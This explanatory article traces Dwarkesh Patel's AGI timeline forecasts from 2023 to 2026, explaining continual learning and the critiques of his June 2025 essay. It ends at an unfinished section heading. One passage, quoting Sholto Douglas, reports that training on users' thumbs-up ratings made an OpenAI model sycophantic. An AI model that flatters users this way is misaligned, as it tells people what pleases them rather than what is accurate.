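# Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 shift toward longer AGI timelines and its reversal in 2026

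## The podcast, the host and what an AGI timeline states

Dwarkesh Patel (born 2000) is a writer and podcaster in San Francisco. He hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a show of long interviews about artificial intelligence, science and history. He also publishes essays, several of them on how soon AI will be able to do what human workers do. People in the field call such a forecast an AGI timeline. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work.

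In June 2025 Patel wrote that his attempts to automate parts of his own podcast work had lengthened his timelines, because AI models do not learn on the job the way an employee does. In a November 2026 essay, he predicted that by 2030 AI will be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" (quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, 2026).

### The podcast and its audience

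Patel started the show in 2020, at 19, from his dorm room at the University of Texas at Austin, while studying computer science. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Dwarkesh Story*, reproduces the New York Times's account of how it began. Patel sent Caplan a cold email about three of his books, then asked to interview him. When Patel had produced only that interview and a couple of blog posts, the founder of a network-equipment company sent him $10,000 to keep going for six months. The economist Tyler Cowen later gave him a grant. Caplan says the podcast now has millions of subscribers.

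Between May 2025 and October 2026, guests on the Dwarkesh Podcast included AI researchers such as Richard Sutton, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, and the heads of Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Patel also released lectures on Russian and Japanese military history, an introduction to general relativity, and an episode on how a few hundred Spaniards toppled the Aztec and Inca empires.

AI researchers follow the show partly because many of their colleagues appear on it and partly because Patel asks technical questions. TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel*, a profile for the magazine's 2024 list of influential people in AI, called the podcast "vital listening for those working on the technology". Core Memory's *Dwarkesh Patel Wants People to Learn Things* praised him for refusing to simplify. TIME also reported a complaint that shows like his are too friendly to technology executives and let them ramble.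 On timelines, at least, the complaint looks overstated. When Patel interviewed Anthropic's chief executive in February 2026, in the episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for the newest kind of training and asked what the theory behind it was. Later he asked why Anthropic was not buying more computing power if AGI was so close.

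*Between Hype and History*, American Affairs' review of *The Scaling Era*, describes Patel as a "writer and podcaster"; he does not do AI research. He assembled the 2025 book with Gavin Leech, largely from his interviews. In the Bankless episode *Dwarkesh Patel*, from the middle of 2025, the hosts asked him why more data and computing power should produce intelligence. He replied that he had asked many AI researchers the same question and did not think anyone understood why.

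Patel does have access to insiders, which gives him an unusual kind of evidence. HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes a story he told Cowen that October. Someone at Anthropic had just told him to expect AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. When Patel asked why, the man said he had inside information but would not say what it was. A listener can take that as a hint about the mood inside one company, but neither Patel nor anyone else outside it could check the information.

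### How to read a timeline

A timeline has two parts, a milestone and a probability distribution over the date when it arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 75% by the end of 2040, and leaves the last 25% for later dates or never. Her median is 2032, meaning she thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. She might give an 8% chance to it arriving during 2032 itself.

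"I expect it in 2032" leaves out most of this. It sounds like confidence in a particular year, and anyone who hears it that way will judge her wrong if AGI hasn't arrived by 1 January 2033, even though she gave that outcome half her probability. Forecasters mostly quote the median rather than the average because the average has no sensible value if AGI might never arrive.

A single point on the curve can also mislead. Someone who gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2040 must have a median before 2040, but that median could be 2030 or 2038. The slope of the curve determines how far the median moves when a forecaster changes her mind. If her curve rises three percentage points a year around the median, a nine-point drop in confidence makes the median three years later, so a modest loss of confidence can look like a dramatic change of date.

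Patel's spoken forecasts often come without these parts. In his October 2026 conversation with Cowen, he said systems that match humans in all cognitive domains were "a couple years away", without giving a probability. A HotAir article paraphrased this as "by the end of this decade". Patel's phrase suggests 2028, while HotAir's allows any date up to 2030. Even "by 2030" is ambiguous, since some people mean before the year begins and others before it ends.

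The milestone causes more trouble than the odds. Imagine two people, Ana and Ben, who agree about everything that will happen in AI, down to the probabilities:

| Milestone | Year by which both give it 50% |
|---|---|
| AI does AI research better than any human team | 2028 |
| AI can do nearly all cognitive work | 2031 |
| AI has in fact replaced half of today's office jobs | 2037 |

Someone asks Ana and Ben when "AGI" will come. Ana says 2028, meaning the research milestone, and Ben says 2037, meaning the effect on jobs. Their answers are nine years apart, but they don't disagree, because they are dating different events.

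An AGI timeline depends on which milestone it predicts. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several milestones a timeline may refer to, including the existence of a system with given abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome. He also reports the November 2026 forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its members distinguish a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research, from a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate all white-collar work. All of them thought the first was likely to arrive in 2027, but on the same day they gave odds between 35% and 65% that the second would arrive before 2028. A new date shows a change of mind only if the milestone stays the same, as when Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median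 for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

Amodei's milestone is "a country of geniuses in a data center". Patel has used more than one. In the Bankless interview, a host gave 2028 as the date for an AI that could do Patel's taxes from start to finish, and "somewhere around 2032" for one that could replace human labour. Patel accepted the first date and complained that people had read too much into the title of his essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He said he had been arguing against people who put AGI two years away. By December 2025 he was defining AGI as the full automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His November 2026 forecast is for superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which appears to be a more demanding milestone. If he moves to an earlier date and a more demanding milestone at the same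 time, the difference in years understates how much his view has changed.

### How models learn, and when they stop

Patel's 2025 argument depends on a distinction between what a model learns before its release and what it learns afterwards.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Anything the model learns about chemistry or French is stored in the weights.

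Developers then train the model further, and one method for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*RLVR*). The model attempts a maths or coding problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever the successful attempts had in common. The method requires a task that a program can check and a model that sometimes succeeds, because if every attempt fails, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Patel told Bankless that models had only recently become good enough for this.

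After release, the developer freezes the model's weights. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change the model. When a product seems to remember its user, it is looking up notes in a separate database. Freezing the weights keeps people from corrupting the model through their feedback.

A frozen model can still adapt within a session by using the text in its *context window*. This is the text it can take into account at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. If a user shows it three invoices filed the way a firm likes them, it will probably file the fourth correctly. This is *in-context learning*, which OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in 2020. Patel told Bankless that it is very human-like, both in its speed and in what the model picks out as important. The model loses what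 it learned when the session ends, which Patel compared to working with an amnesiac employee.

The obvious remedy is a longer window, but that takes much more computation. In the standard design, the transformer, the model compares each token with every token before it. A text of *n* tokens therefore takes roughly *n*²/2 comparisons, so doubling its length quadruples the work. Going from a million tokens to a billion multiplies the work by a million. (Patel applied the fourfold increase to the last token alone. Strictly, that token takes about twice as much work, and the whole text takes four times as much.) He added that published methods for making attention more efficient, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, had reduced the work by a constant factor, but that it still grew with the square of the text's length.

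He was less convincing when he said that a window of one or two million tokens holds at most an hour of conversation. Transformer equates two million tokens with about 25 novels, which would take far longer than an hour to read aloud. The limit is therefore less restrictive than he suggested, though it may still matter in office work, because an AI agent working through files and screenshots fills the window much faster than a person talking does.

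*Sample efficiency* is how much a learner improves from each example or attempt. Models are far less sample-efficient than people. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would have heard about 130 million by the age of 18, while pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so a model needs thousands of times as many words. Whether this comparison is fair depends on what counts as the human's training. Patel himself raised the possibility that pretraining corresponds to evolution as well as to childhood, in which case people also had a very long head start.

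A model learns quickly from its context, but that learning doesn't last. Training the weights produces lasting learning, but it takes vast amounts of data and stops before customers use the model. Neither method lets a model learn like a new employee, who gets better over six months from a few dozen corrections and keeps the improvement.

The missing ability is usually called *continual learning*, a term people use in two senses. In the wide sense, it means any lasting improvement a model gains from use after release, which could include improvement from good notes that the system writes and rereads. In the narrow sense, the model's weights must change in response to that use. Transformer's article uses the term in the narrow sense and treats stored notes as a workaround. The definition affects whether a forecast counts as correct. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that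 continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. A system with excellent notes and frozen weights would fulfill that prediction only in the wide sense.

Changing the weights after release is hard because of *catastrophic forgetting*. A network's knowledge of French and chemistry is spread over the same weights, so when an algorithm adjusts those weights to fit new material without also training on old material, performance on the old tasks can collapse. Researchers first saw this more than 35 years ago in tiny networks. It still happens in large models, and there is some evidence that it is worse in bigger ones. Human brains seem to avoid the problem by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns that barely overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly.

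Developers can reduce catastrophic forgetting by mixing old data in with the new, but they then have to pay to train on the old data again. They can also leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, a method called low-rank adaptation. The extra weights are cheap enough to make a set for each customer, and they suit small adjustments, but Transformer's writer doubts that they can add a large new skill. Continual learning in the wide sense does not require changing the weights, so a person can think catastrophic forgetting is far from solved and still expect models that learn on the job quite soon.

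## What Patel forecast before June 2025

In December 2023, Patel gave odds on AGI at the end of *Will scaling work?*, an essay written as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. They argue over whether AI companies can reach AGI by scaling, which means training ever larger language models on more data with more computing power. Patel expected AI that could automate most cognitive labour by 2040 "or much sooner" if scaling kept working, and a much longer and harder path if it didn't.

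### The Skeptic's arithmetic

The Skeptic begins by estimating that it would take 10³⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations such as multiplications) to train a model that can write a scientific paper. He treats this ability as the least an AI would need to take over AI research. He gets the figure by extending the curves that relate a model's performance to its training compute, up to the point where the model could write a manuscript indistinguishable from a human's. Patel called these curves "handwavy".

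The target is about a billion times the compute of the largest models of 2023, which would put those models at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP.

Getting from compute to data takes one more step. The compute in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of weights in the model, *N*, multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on, *D*:

*C* ∝ *N* × *D*

With a fixed budget, a developer can train a big model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it, and both extremes waste compute. Patel used a rule that researchers call Chinchilla scaling, after a 2022 DeepMind model, which is to increase the weights and the data in equal proportion. Each then grows with the square root of compute. A developer with a hundred times more compute wants ten times the weights and ten times the text. For a billion times more compute, the sum is:

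√(10⁹) ≈ 32,000

So the model needs about 32,000 times more text, or four and a half orders of magnitude. Patel wrote five, or 100,000 times, and seems to have rounded up.

Making up a data shortfall of five orders of magnitude would take nearly seventeen doublings in data efficiency. The Skeptic worries that people hear the phrase as something like "five times" and assume that a couple of doublings would be enough. He accepts that algorithms will get better at using data, that models can learn from more than text, and that developers can show a model the same text several times. But he regards these as one-off gains, while the scaling curves require exponentially more data. Developers could also use the extra compute to train a bigger model on the same data, but Patel noted that this makes up for only a slight shortage.

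The result depends heavily on the estimate of required compute. If 10³¹ FLOP were enough, the model would need about 300 times more text instead of 32,000 times more. That would still be a serious shortage, but better algorithms and new kinds of data might cover it.

The Skeptic also worries about how badly the models generalise. By his estimate, the models of 2023 had trained on as much data as a person would see in 20,000 years, and they still reasoned poorly. He doubts that such a system would do much better with 100,000 times as much data, or two billion years' worth.

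### Can models make their own data?

The Believer proposes generating more data to make up for the shortage. Models can write synthetic data, which is text for other models to train on. They can also improve through self-play, where a model attempts problems and trains on its successful attempts. DeepMind's AlphaGo got better at the board game Go partly by playing against itself.

According to the Skeptic, Go was an unusually easy case. Every game ends in a win or a loss, so AlphaGo had a clear signal to learn from. New reasoning has no such result to check it against, and language models had so far been unable to correct their own reasoning. AlphaGo also used a huge amount of compute to search the moves of one board game. Searching through possible lines of thought would take far more, and the Skeptic adds this to the billionfold increase in compute he has already counted.

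The Believer replies that a model only has to be better at spotting mistakes in its reasoning than at avoiding them, and he thinks GPT-4 already was. He then describes how training could take off. A model might at first get a long proof right once in a hundred attempts. Developers would reward that success until the model got ten in a hundred right, and later ninety. They would then move on to longer problems, which the improved model could sometimes solve.

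Patel had little evidence in 2023 that self-play would work. Nearly all the researchers he talked to at the big AI companies were confident that it would, but they told him they couldn't go into specifics. Amodei had said on the podcast that data would probably not be a blocker, but he also declined to give details. The Skeptic objects that such people have an emotional or financial interest in scaling. He adds that nobody had used reinforcement learning to give a model new abilities rather than bring out ones it already had.

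The Believer's account turned out to be a good description of RLVR, the method behind OpenAI's o1, which came out in late 2024. RLVR worked first in maths and coding, where a program can check the answer, so the Skeptic's objection about judging open-ended reasoning still stood. Patel told Bankless that although the recipe DeepSeek later published for a similar model wasn't complicated, o1 hadn't arrived until about two years after GPT-4. If a simple idea took that long to get working, he thought, the remaining obstacles to AGI might also take longer than people imagined.

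### Had scaling worked so far?

The two characters also disagree about the past. The Believer points to steady improvement over eight orders of magnitude of compute. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute. He also thinks companies could buy 10,000 times GPT-4's compute for less than 1% of world GDP, and notes that British railway investment peaked at 7% of the country's GDP in 1847. But 10,000 times is only four of the nine orders of magnitude the Skeptic says are needed. Most of the rest would have to come from better chips and algorithms.

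The Skeptic thinks the Believer's benchmarks mostly test memory. He picked random questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, one of which asked who was president when Bill Clinton was born. On SWE-bench, where models fix problems in real software by themselves, GPT-4 scored 1.7% and Claude 2 scored 4.8%. Models have since scored far higher. His broader complaint, that common benchmarks did not measure whether a model could do a job over a month, has held up better.

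That is close to what Patel would argue in 2025, and a passage in the essay's appendix, which describes one version of the learning problem, is closer still. In it the Skeptic, the character Patel thought was probably wrong, says that a child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, while a model has to encounter the idea many times in many contexts before it can use it.

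### The 70% forecast

At the end of the essay, Patel dropped the characters and gave his own "tentative" probabilities. He saw a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right and language models, and anything much like them, were a dead end.

He leaned towards the Believer because people who believed in scaling had found the progress of the previous few years unsurprising, and some had described it in advance. Skeptics could explain GPT-4 away as a giant lookup table, but none of them had predicted that such a table would do so well. But he also pointed out that fusion power and flying cars have proved intractable even though they are possible in theory, and he thought that if synthetic data and self-play failed, there was no other way to keep improving the models.

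The two probabilities add up to 100%. Taken literally, they rule out language models reaching AGI in 2045, or a very different kind of AI reaching it by 2040. Patel presumably didn't mean that, and the 30% is better read as a rough figure for everything else.

He also didn't say how he spread the 70% over the years. If we assume for simplicity that AGI, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving each year, that chance is about 7%, with a median in 2033 and roughly a one-in-four chance by the end of 2027. Patel never endorsed this curve, and his own could have been much flatter or steeper. Still, someone with his forecast could think AGI within four years was unlikely and take the possibility quite seriously.

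Patel assumed that learning what he didn't know would probably shorten his timelines, because AI companies had stopped publishing much of their research.

### The 60% forecast and its date

Patel published no essay on AI forecasting in 2024. His *Essays* page lists only a podcast update and some notes on China for that year. He did discuss AI in interviews, where he tended to argue both sides. One undated example is Fundrise's *Are we vastly underestimating AI?*, which he recorded after interviewing Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher with very short timelines. Patel told the host, Fundrise's chief executive, that AGI could plausibly bring economic growth of tens of percent. When the host asked what might limit progress, Patel imagined looking back from 2040 and wondering why nothing had happened. He said the likely explanation would be that people had mistaken a growing library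 of memorised patterns for general intelligence, though companies might also have run out of data. He warned the host that he would try to say the opposite of whatever he heard, because he thought there were good arguments for both positions.

Patel's next published forecast, in his book *The Scaling Era*, was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. The show notes of Limitless Podcast, the Bankless programme on AI, present this as the conclusion of his interview there, so a reader could easily mistake it for a result of the June 2025 essay. In the transcript, one of the hosts reads the figure from the book and asks Patel how he arrived at it.

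Patel must have recorded that interview after 2 June 2025, because the hosts discuss the essay he published that day. He probably recorded it in late June or July, since they also mention Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* and roughly a month of news about Meta's $100 million signing bonuses. The book came out earlier, on 25 March, when Patel announced its launch in the Dwarkesh Podcast's question-and-answer episode *AMA* (2025). Unless he changed the figure between the digital and print editions, he had settled on 60% at least two months before the essay on continual learning.

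When the Bankless host asked for his reasons, Patel said he had thought about which abilities models still lacked and what stood in the way. He also had a general sense that things take longer than expected and that progress slows down. He defended moving the goalposts. AI had passed the Turing test and learned to reason without becoming AGI, so people had been wrong about what was missing, and he thought they might be wrong again once someone solved continual learning. He gave these reasons after the June essay, so they may not be exactly the ones he had when he wrote the book.

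Arena Magazine's review of the book highlighted a footnote in which Patel warns that each of his interviewees defines AGI differently. His own definition also varied. In 2023 he wrote about automating "most cognitive labor", while on Bankless he suggested perhaps 90% of what people can do at a desk. A stricter definition could therefore explain part of the fall from 70% to 60%.

According to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025), Patel also said on 28 March that there was a 10–20% chance of AI stalling for fifty years or more, mainly because deep learning might be the wrong approach. The source is a summary rather than a transcript, so the figure may not be exact. If it is right, and if "stalling" means no AGI, that left another 20–30% for AGI arriving after 2040 but within about fifty years.

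### Essays and interviews in early 2025

Patel published two AI essays between January and April 2025, neither of them about when AGI would arrive. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, from 31 January, he argued that people were overlooking the advantages AIs would get from being digital. He later told Bankless, as an example, that a company could make unlimited copies of a model that had mastered some field, then merge what all the copies learned back into one model. *Questions about the Future of AI*, from 21 April, covers economics, history, training, deployment and investment.

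Patel's views on the size of AGI's effects were close to those of the most excited people in the field, but he was more moderate about when it would arrive. His essay on firms describes a drastic change, but this doesn't imply short timelines, because a person can expect AGI to transform the economy and also expect to wait fifteen years for it.

His views are harder to determine from his interviews that spring because he changed sides depending on the guest. On 3 April he talked to the blogger Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about their scenario of an intelligence explosion in 2027. In the notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI 2027* (2025), Patel wrote that he "came in skeptical". He told his guests that he had changed his mind about an intelligence explosion three or four times in the conversations leading up to the recording.

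Patel then told them that when ChatGPT came out, friends of his who were credible thinkers on AI believed the coding agent had already arrived. They thought GPT-4 would do the engineering and everything else would follow. He said each stage had instead been much harder than the strongest optimists expected. As evidence, he cited rumours of disappointing attempts to train larger models, the years it had taken to develop the reinforcement learning behind o1, and the fact that call-centre workers still had their jobs. Alexander replied that AI experts in surveys had usually predicted milestones would come later than they did.

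Patel also asked how much of the work of organising an office happy hour an AI could do by the end of 2025. He thought the task might take a person thirty minutes. Kokotajlo expected an AI that sort of worked but was unreliable, and would make some hilarious mistakes if anyone tried to run their life with it.

Soon afterwards Patel argued for shorter timelines when he interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had run the research group Epoch AI and expected the full automation of remote work to take decades. Patel objected that the models already seemed "almost there". He said that turning a raw language model into a competent chatbot had taken only about 1% more compute, and that reasoning had also taken little extra compute. He asked why working on a computer for long stretches should be any different.

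He also cited a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of tasks models could complete, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling every seven months. He suggested that if this trend continued, models could be doing tasks of a month or a year by 2030. This fits the arithmetic, since ten doublings take a little under six years and turn a one-hour task into one of about a thousand hours, or half a working year.

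Erdil expected models to be able to book a flight by the end of the year, but Besiroglu said that this was very different from being able to use a computer independently for any task. Patel said that the other things people do on a computer are made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil replied that, by that logic, everything people do is just moving parts of their bodies, and the hard part is putting the movements together. Patel then brought up Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red, which he didn't think it had been trained to do. Erdil said that Claude could probably give decent advice to a player stuck in Mount Moon, a cave in the game, but could get stuck there for 48 hours when it played. Patel thought the model only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, but Erdil questioned whether that was easy.

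Patel may well have believed much of this. He compared the models with himself, saying that he too got distracted and found it hard to keep a long plan in his head. But he had put the opposite case to Alexander and Kokotajlo only a short time before, and in neither exchange did he offer a date of his own. An interviewer who pushes back on everyone is hard to place on a timeline. (He also disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize, the company Erdil and Besiroglu had founded to automate all work.)

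In May, Patel interviewed two friends from Anthropic, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. He spent about fifteen minutes on whether continual learning is a key bottleneck, so he was evidently discussing the idea with people who build the models before he published it in June.

### A bullish tone without a short date

Patel does not appear to have published a forecast before June 2025 that put AGI within a few years. Both of his published probabilities cover the period to 2040. A median in the early 2030s would fit either of them, but he didn't state one.

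In the question-and-answer episode in March, Patel sounded as if he took short AGI timelines seriously, but he spoke of them conditionally. When Bricken asked whether his timelines had changed how he lived, Patel said he had never looked into opening a Roth IRA, an American retirement account. When Douglas asked how he was preparing for fast timelines, he said that if they were fast, there would be about six months in which people made the most important decisions in history, and an AI podcast might be useful then. He also said that models lacked the long-term coherence needed to build a successful company, and that even getting an office was complicated. He had changed his mind in the previous week about the possibility of an intelligence explosion, after talking to people at Epoch, but he didn't say in which direction.

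Patel may have given an earlier date aloud. Every's *Transcript* (2024) records an interview that ends with rapid-fire questions on AGI and the probability of catastrophe, but the full text is available only to paying subscribers. Any early year he named there would be a quick spoken answer, given seven months after he published his forecast of 70% by 2040 with his reasons.

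## June 2025: the attempts to automate podcast work

On 2 June 2025 Patel published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, which starts from his own experience. Patel (2025) estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help with his podcast after recording, and he had trouble making them useful. He wrote that this had extended his timelines, but did not say what they had been or how far they had moved. In a Twitter thread quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he called his timelines "slightly longer" than those of many of his guests, which does not show how far his own view had changed.

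### The trials

Patel gave language models three tasks: rewriting automatically generated transcripts to read as if a person had edited them, picking interview passages that would make good Twitter clips, and writing an essay with him, passage by passage. He thought they should be especially good at this work because each task is short and self-contained, with text as both input and output, but he scored the models 5 out of 10.

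This impressed Patel in a way, but it bothered him that the models didn't improve as he worked with them. He could keep rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives at the start of every session), but in his experience this produced nothing like the progress an employee makes.

Patel saw the problem most clearly when co-writing essays with a model. He would give it an outline and ask it to draft each passage. Its suggestions for the first four paragraphs or so were bad, so he rewrote those paragraphs from scratch and showed the model his versions. It then began to make good suggestions, having learned some of his style in context from a few corrections. The model lost all of this when the session ended, and he had to start again with the next essay.

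Patel ran into a related problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which periodically replaces the conversation with a summary during long sessions. After a summary, Claude Code would often undo an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He expected summaries to work even less well outside software engineering, where less of what matters is written down.

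Patel had described the same frustration in May, when he interviewed Douglas and Bricken for *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. Bricken asked whether he was giving the models enough context and the tools to find more. Douglas suspected that a model trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from the podcast would become incredibly good at whatever Patel wanted, but he conceded that Patel had no way to set this up. Douglas was working on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, so this concession is decent support for Patel's complaint.

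Douglas also explained why such a mechanism is hard to build. Users' thumbs-up ratings can be a terrible training signal, as OpenAI had found when one of its models became sycophantic. When Douglas programmed with Claude, he sometimes closed a suggestion that was 90% right and copied out the part he wanted. A system that learned from his behaviour might count that as a failure.

### What the trials leave out

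Patel's attempts were a weak experiment. He published no logs with the essay, so nobody can check which models he used for which task, how his prompts changed, or when he spent the hundred hours. He mentions that Claude 4 Opus could "technically" rewrite his transcripts, but Anthropic had released that model less than two weeks before the essay, so he probably spent most of the time on older ones. He was also the only judge, and he knew which drafts came from a machine.

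Patel's rating of 5 out of 10 measures how good the models were, but his argument is about whether they got better. To show that they didn't, he would have needed scores from the beginning and end of his attempts, and a control, such as a new human editor who received the same corrections.

Part of Patel's argument doesn't need an experiment, because a customer's corrections don't change a released model's weights. His trials could have added evidence on whether better instructions, saved examples or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can make up for this. Patel reported that better instructions couldn't. He didn't report trying a library of saved examples or fine-tuning a model for any of the three tasks.

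He could have tested both fairly easily. He could have taken thirty interviews that his editors had already finished, given a model the raw and edited transcripts of twenty, and had it edit the other ten. Outside readers could then have compared its versions with the editors' without knowing which was which. He could have repeated the comparison with a fine-tuned model.

Patel posted one of his transcript tools publicly on his GitHub account, dwarkeshsp. The script gets a raw transcript from a speech-recognition service, cuts it into pieces of about 8,000 characters, and sends each piece with its audio to an experimental version of Google's Gemini. Patel uses the same prompt for every piece, asking for text that reads like an interview in a printed book and giving one made-up example of a passage before and after editing. The script processes up to ten pieces at once and has no way to store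 corrections.

Patel didn't link this script to the essay, and he may have built better tools. But if the script is typical, the model couldn't learn from one piece of a transcript how to treat the next, so it couldn't show even the temporary improvement he saw when co-writing. An easy thing to try would be replacing the script's made-up example with several real passages that his editors had finished.

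I would put more weight on what Patel did with his money.

He still hired a person to do the transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus could produce rough ones and he clearly wanted the tools to work. The hire doesn't prove that he chose a person for their ability to learn, since a person may also be more reliable or handle other jobs, but it is stronger evidence than his own rating of the tools.

### From a lost session to a lost job

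Patel drew a conclusion about the whole economy from this. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A user can't make a model better at a job in a lasting way by giving it feedback.
2. People are useful at work mainly because they do get better. They build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies with practice, which Patel thinks matters more than raw intelligence.
3. A model can therefore do many of the tasks in a job without being able to hold the job.
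4. Employers will go on hiring people, as Patel does for transcripts.
5. If AI progress stopped now, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away.

Patel illustrated the first step with an analogy to learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead gives each student one attempt, ending at the first mistake, and writes down what went wrong for the next student. That student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails too, so the teacher improves the notes. Patel thought nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, and that users have no other way to teach language models.

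The analogy shows how much a written summary can lose, but it makes the problem look harder than it was for Patel's own tasks. Text can only describe a physical skill like playing the saxophone, but an edited transcript is itself text, so Patel could give a model the finished work as well as a description of it. The model also already knows how to write, while the student starts out unable to play. Mowshowitz added that a user can send the same "student" in again as often as he likes, in exactly the same mental state, with notes hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The analogy fits the choice of clips better, because Patel may not be able to say why one clip works and another doesn't.

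Patel considered reinforcement learning as another way to teach a model, but objected that his editors had become extremely good without anyone building a training environment for each part of their work. They had noticed small things for themselves and thought about what the audience liked and what excited him. He could imagine a smarter model that took a general comment, generated its own practice problems and trained on them, but this sounded "really hard" to him, and he didn't know whether it would work across different kinds of tasks. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

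Patel gave the 25% figure in reply to Bricken, who had claimed in the May interview that companies would automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stalled completely, because the tasks are so valuable and data on them is easy enough to collect. Bricken thought this would hold even if developers had to spoon-feed every task to the model. Douglas agreed, provided developers had enough of the right data, and imagined training a model on recordings of every screen in America.

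Data that automated a whole occupation could easily be worth $500 million. An occupation with 100,000 workers who each earn $80,000 costs employers $8 billion a year, so a model that replaced all of them would save employers $500 million in about three weeks. The dispute is over whether the data could produce such a model. Recordings of a thousand video editors might teach it to edit video, but they wouldn't contain Patel's preferences or his audience's reaction to last week's episode. Patel accepted that more data might let AIs do many subtasks "somewhat satisfactorily", but still thought they couldn't work as employees.

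Bricken's prediction covers five years in which companies collect data and train on it, while Patel's number has no deadline and assumes that progress stops today. Patel then wrote that more data alone would leave white-collar work in a substantially similar position, but he gave no number for that case. If AI progress stalled and 40% of white-collar jobs disappeared over the next five years, both men would have been wrong.

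Patel also didn't explain how he got to 25%, and the earlier steps don't provide a number. Whether a model can do a whole job doesn't determine how many jobs remain. Suppose ten people at a firm write reports, and a model takes over summarising documents, which is 30% of their work. The model can't replace any one of them, but seven people can now do the work of ten. The firm might let three go, or it might keep all ten because reports have become cheaper and clients want more of them.

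### Could Patel have taught the models?

Several replies dispute the observation itself, or at least Patel's claim that a user is stuck with the abilities a model has on release. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Patel's essay that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve these podcasting tasks. He argued that an AI could run the training loop itself and that companies just hadn't made this an easy-to-use feature.

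This is quite plausible for transcripts. A hundred two-hour interviews, cut into pieces the size of those in Patel's script, would give more than a thousand pairs of raw text and the versions his editors had already produced. Clips and essays look harder, because there are fewer examples and it is less clear what a right answer is.

Baseten (2026) later called continual learning for specialised tasks "essentially solved", though it sells services for training and running models and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. If the work changes, the customer collects new data and retrains the model. But Baseten treated building a model that acts as an employee as a separate, harder problem. That fits both Greenblatt's claim about the podcast tasks and Patel's claim that doing tasks isn't the same as holding a job.

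Mowshowitz thought the essay-writing trouble was "totally, totally a Skill Issue". He argued that if a few paragraphs of Patel's prose were enough to teach the model his style, Patel could save good examples and put them into the context at the start of each session. For Claude Code, Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason for an optimisation in a code comment, where the model would see it before removing anything. He didn't know whether this worked yet, but thought it should. He guessed that about ten such tricks, used together, would be enough, and that he could find them if he had a team and concentrated on it.

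*Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* (Miessler, 2025) consists entirely of the same charge. Daniel Miessler, who has written technical tutorials online for almost thirty years, said that most people he knew in AI spent a hundred hours with the tools every week or two. He inferred from the lost preferences that Patel was using chatbots in a web browser and starting afresh each time, which he called "Level 0" of the skill tree. He said that built-in memory features already prevented the loss of preferences.

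Miessler's guess about the browser is probably wrong. Patel processed transcripts with a script that calls the model, and he used Claude Code for programming. Every (2024) had also profiled him as a heavy user of AI tools for reading and learning. Miessler has a stronger point about memory features, which Patel's essay doesn't discuss by name. But these features rely on stored notes, and Patel's complaint was that written notes leave out too much. Miessler didn't show that memory features were enough for any of the three tasks. He also granted that AI couldn't yet fully replace a high-end video editor, and Patel was still making that point about his own editor in 2026.

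Greenblatt, Mowshowitz and Miessler all proposed remedies, but none reported testing them on work like Patel's. Saved examples would probably have raised his score, and fine-tuning might have raised it further. Still, the amount of skill these remedies require supports Patel's argument. His editors improved because they noticed things for themselves. If a model improves only after its user has spent thousands of hours learning to manage it, or has hired a team to do so, people are doing much of the learning.

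### Do podcasts stand in for office work?

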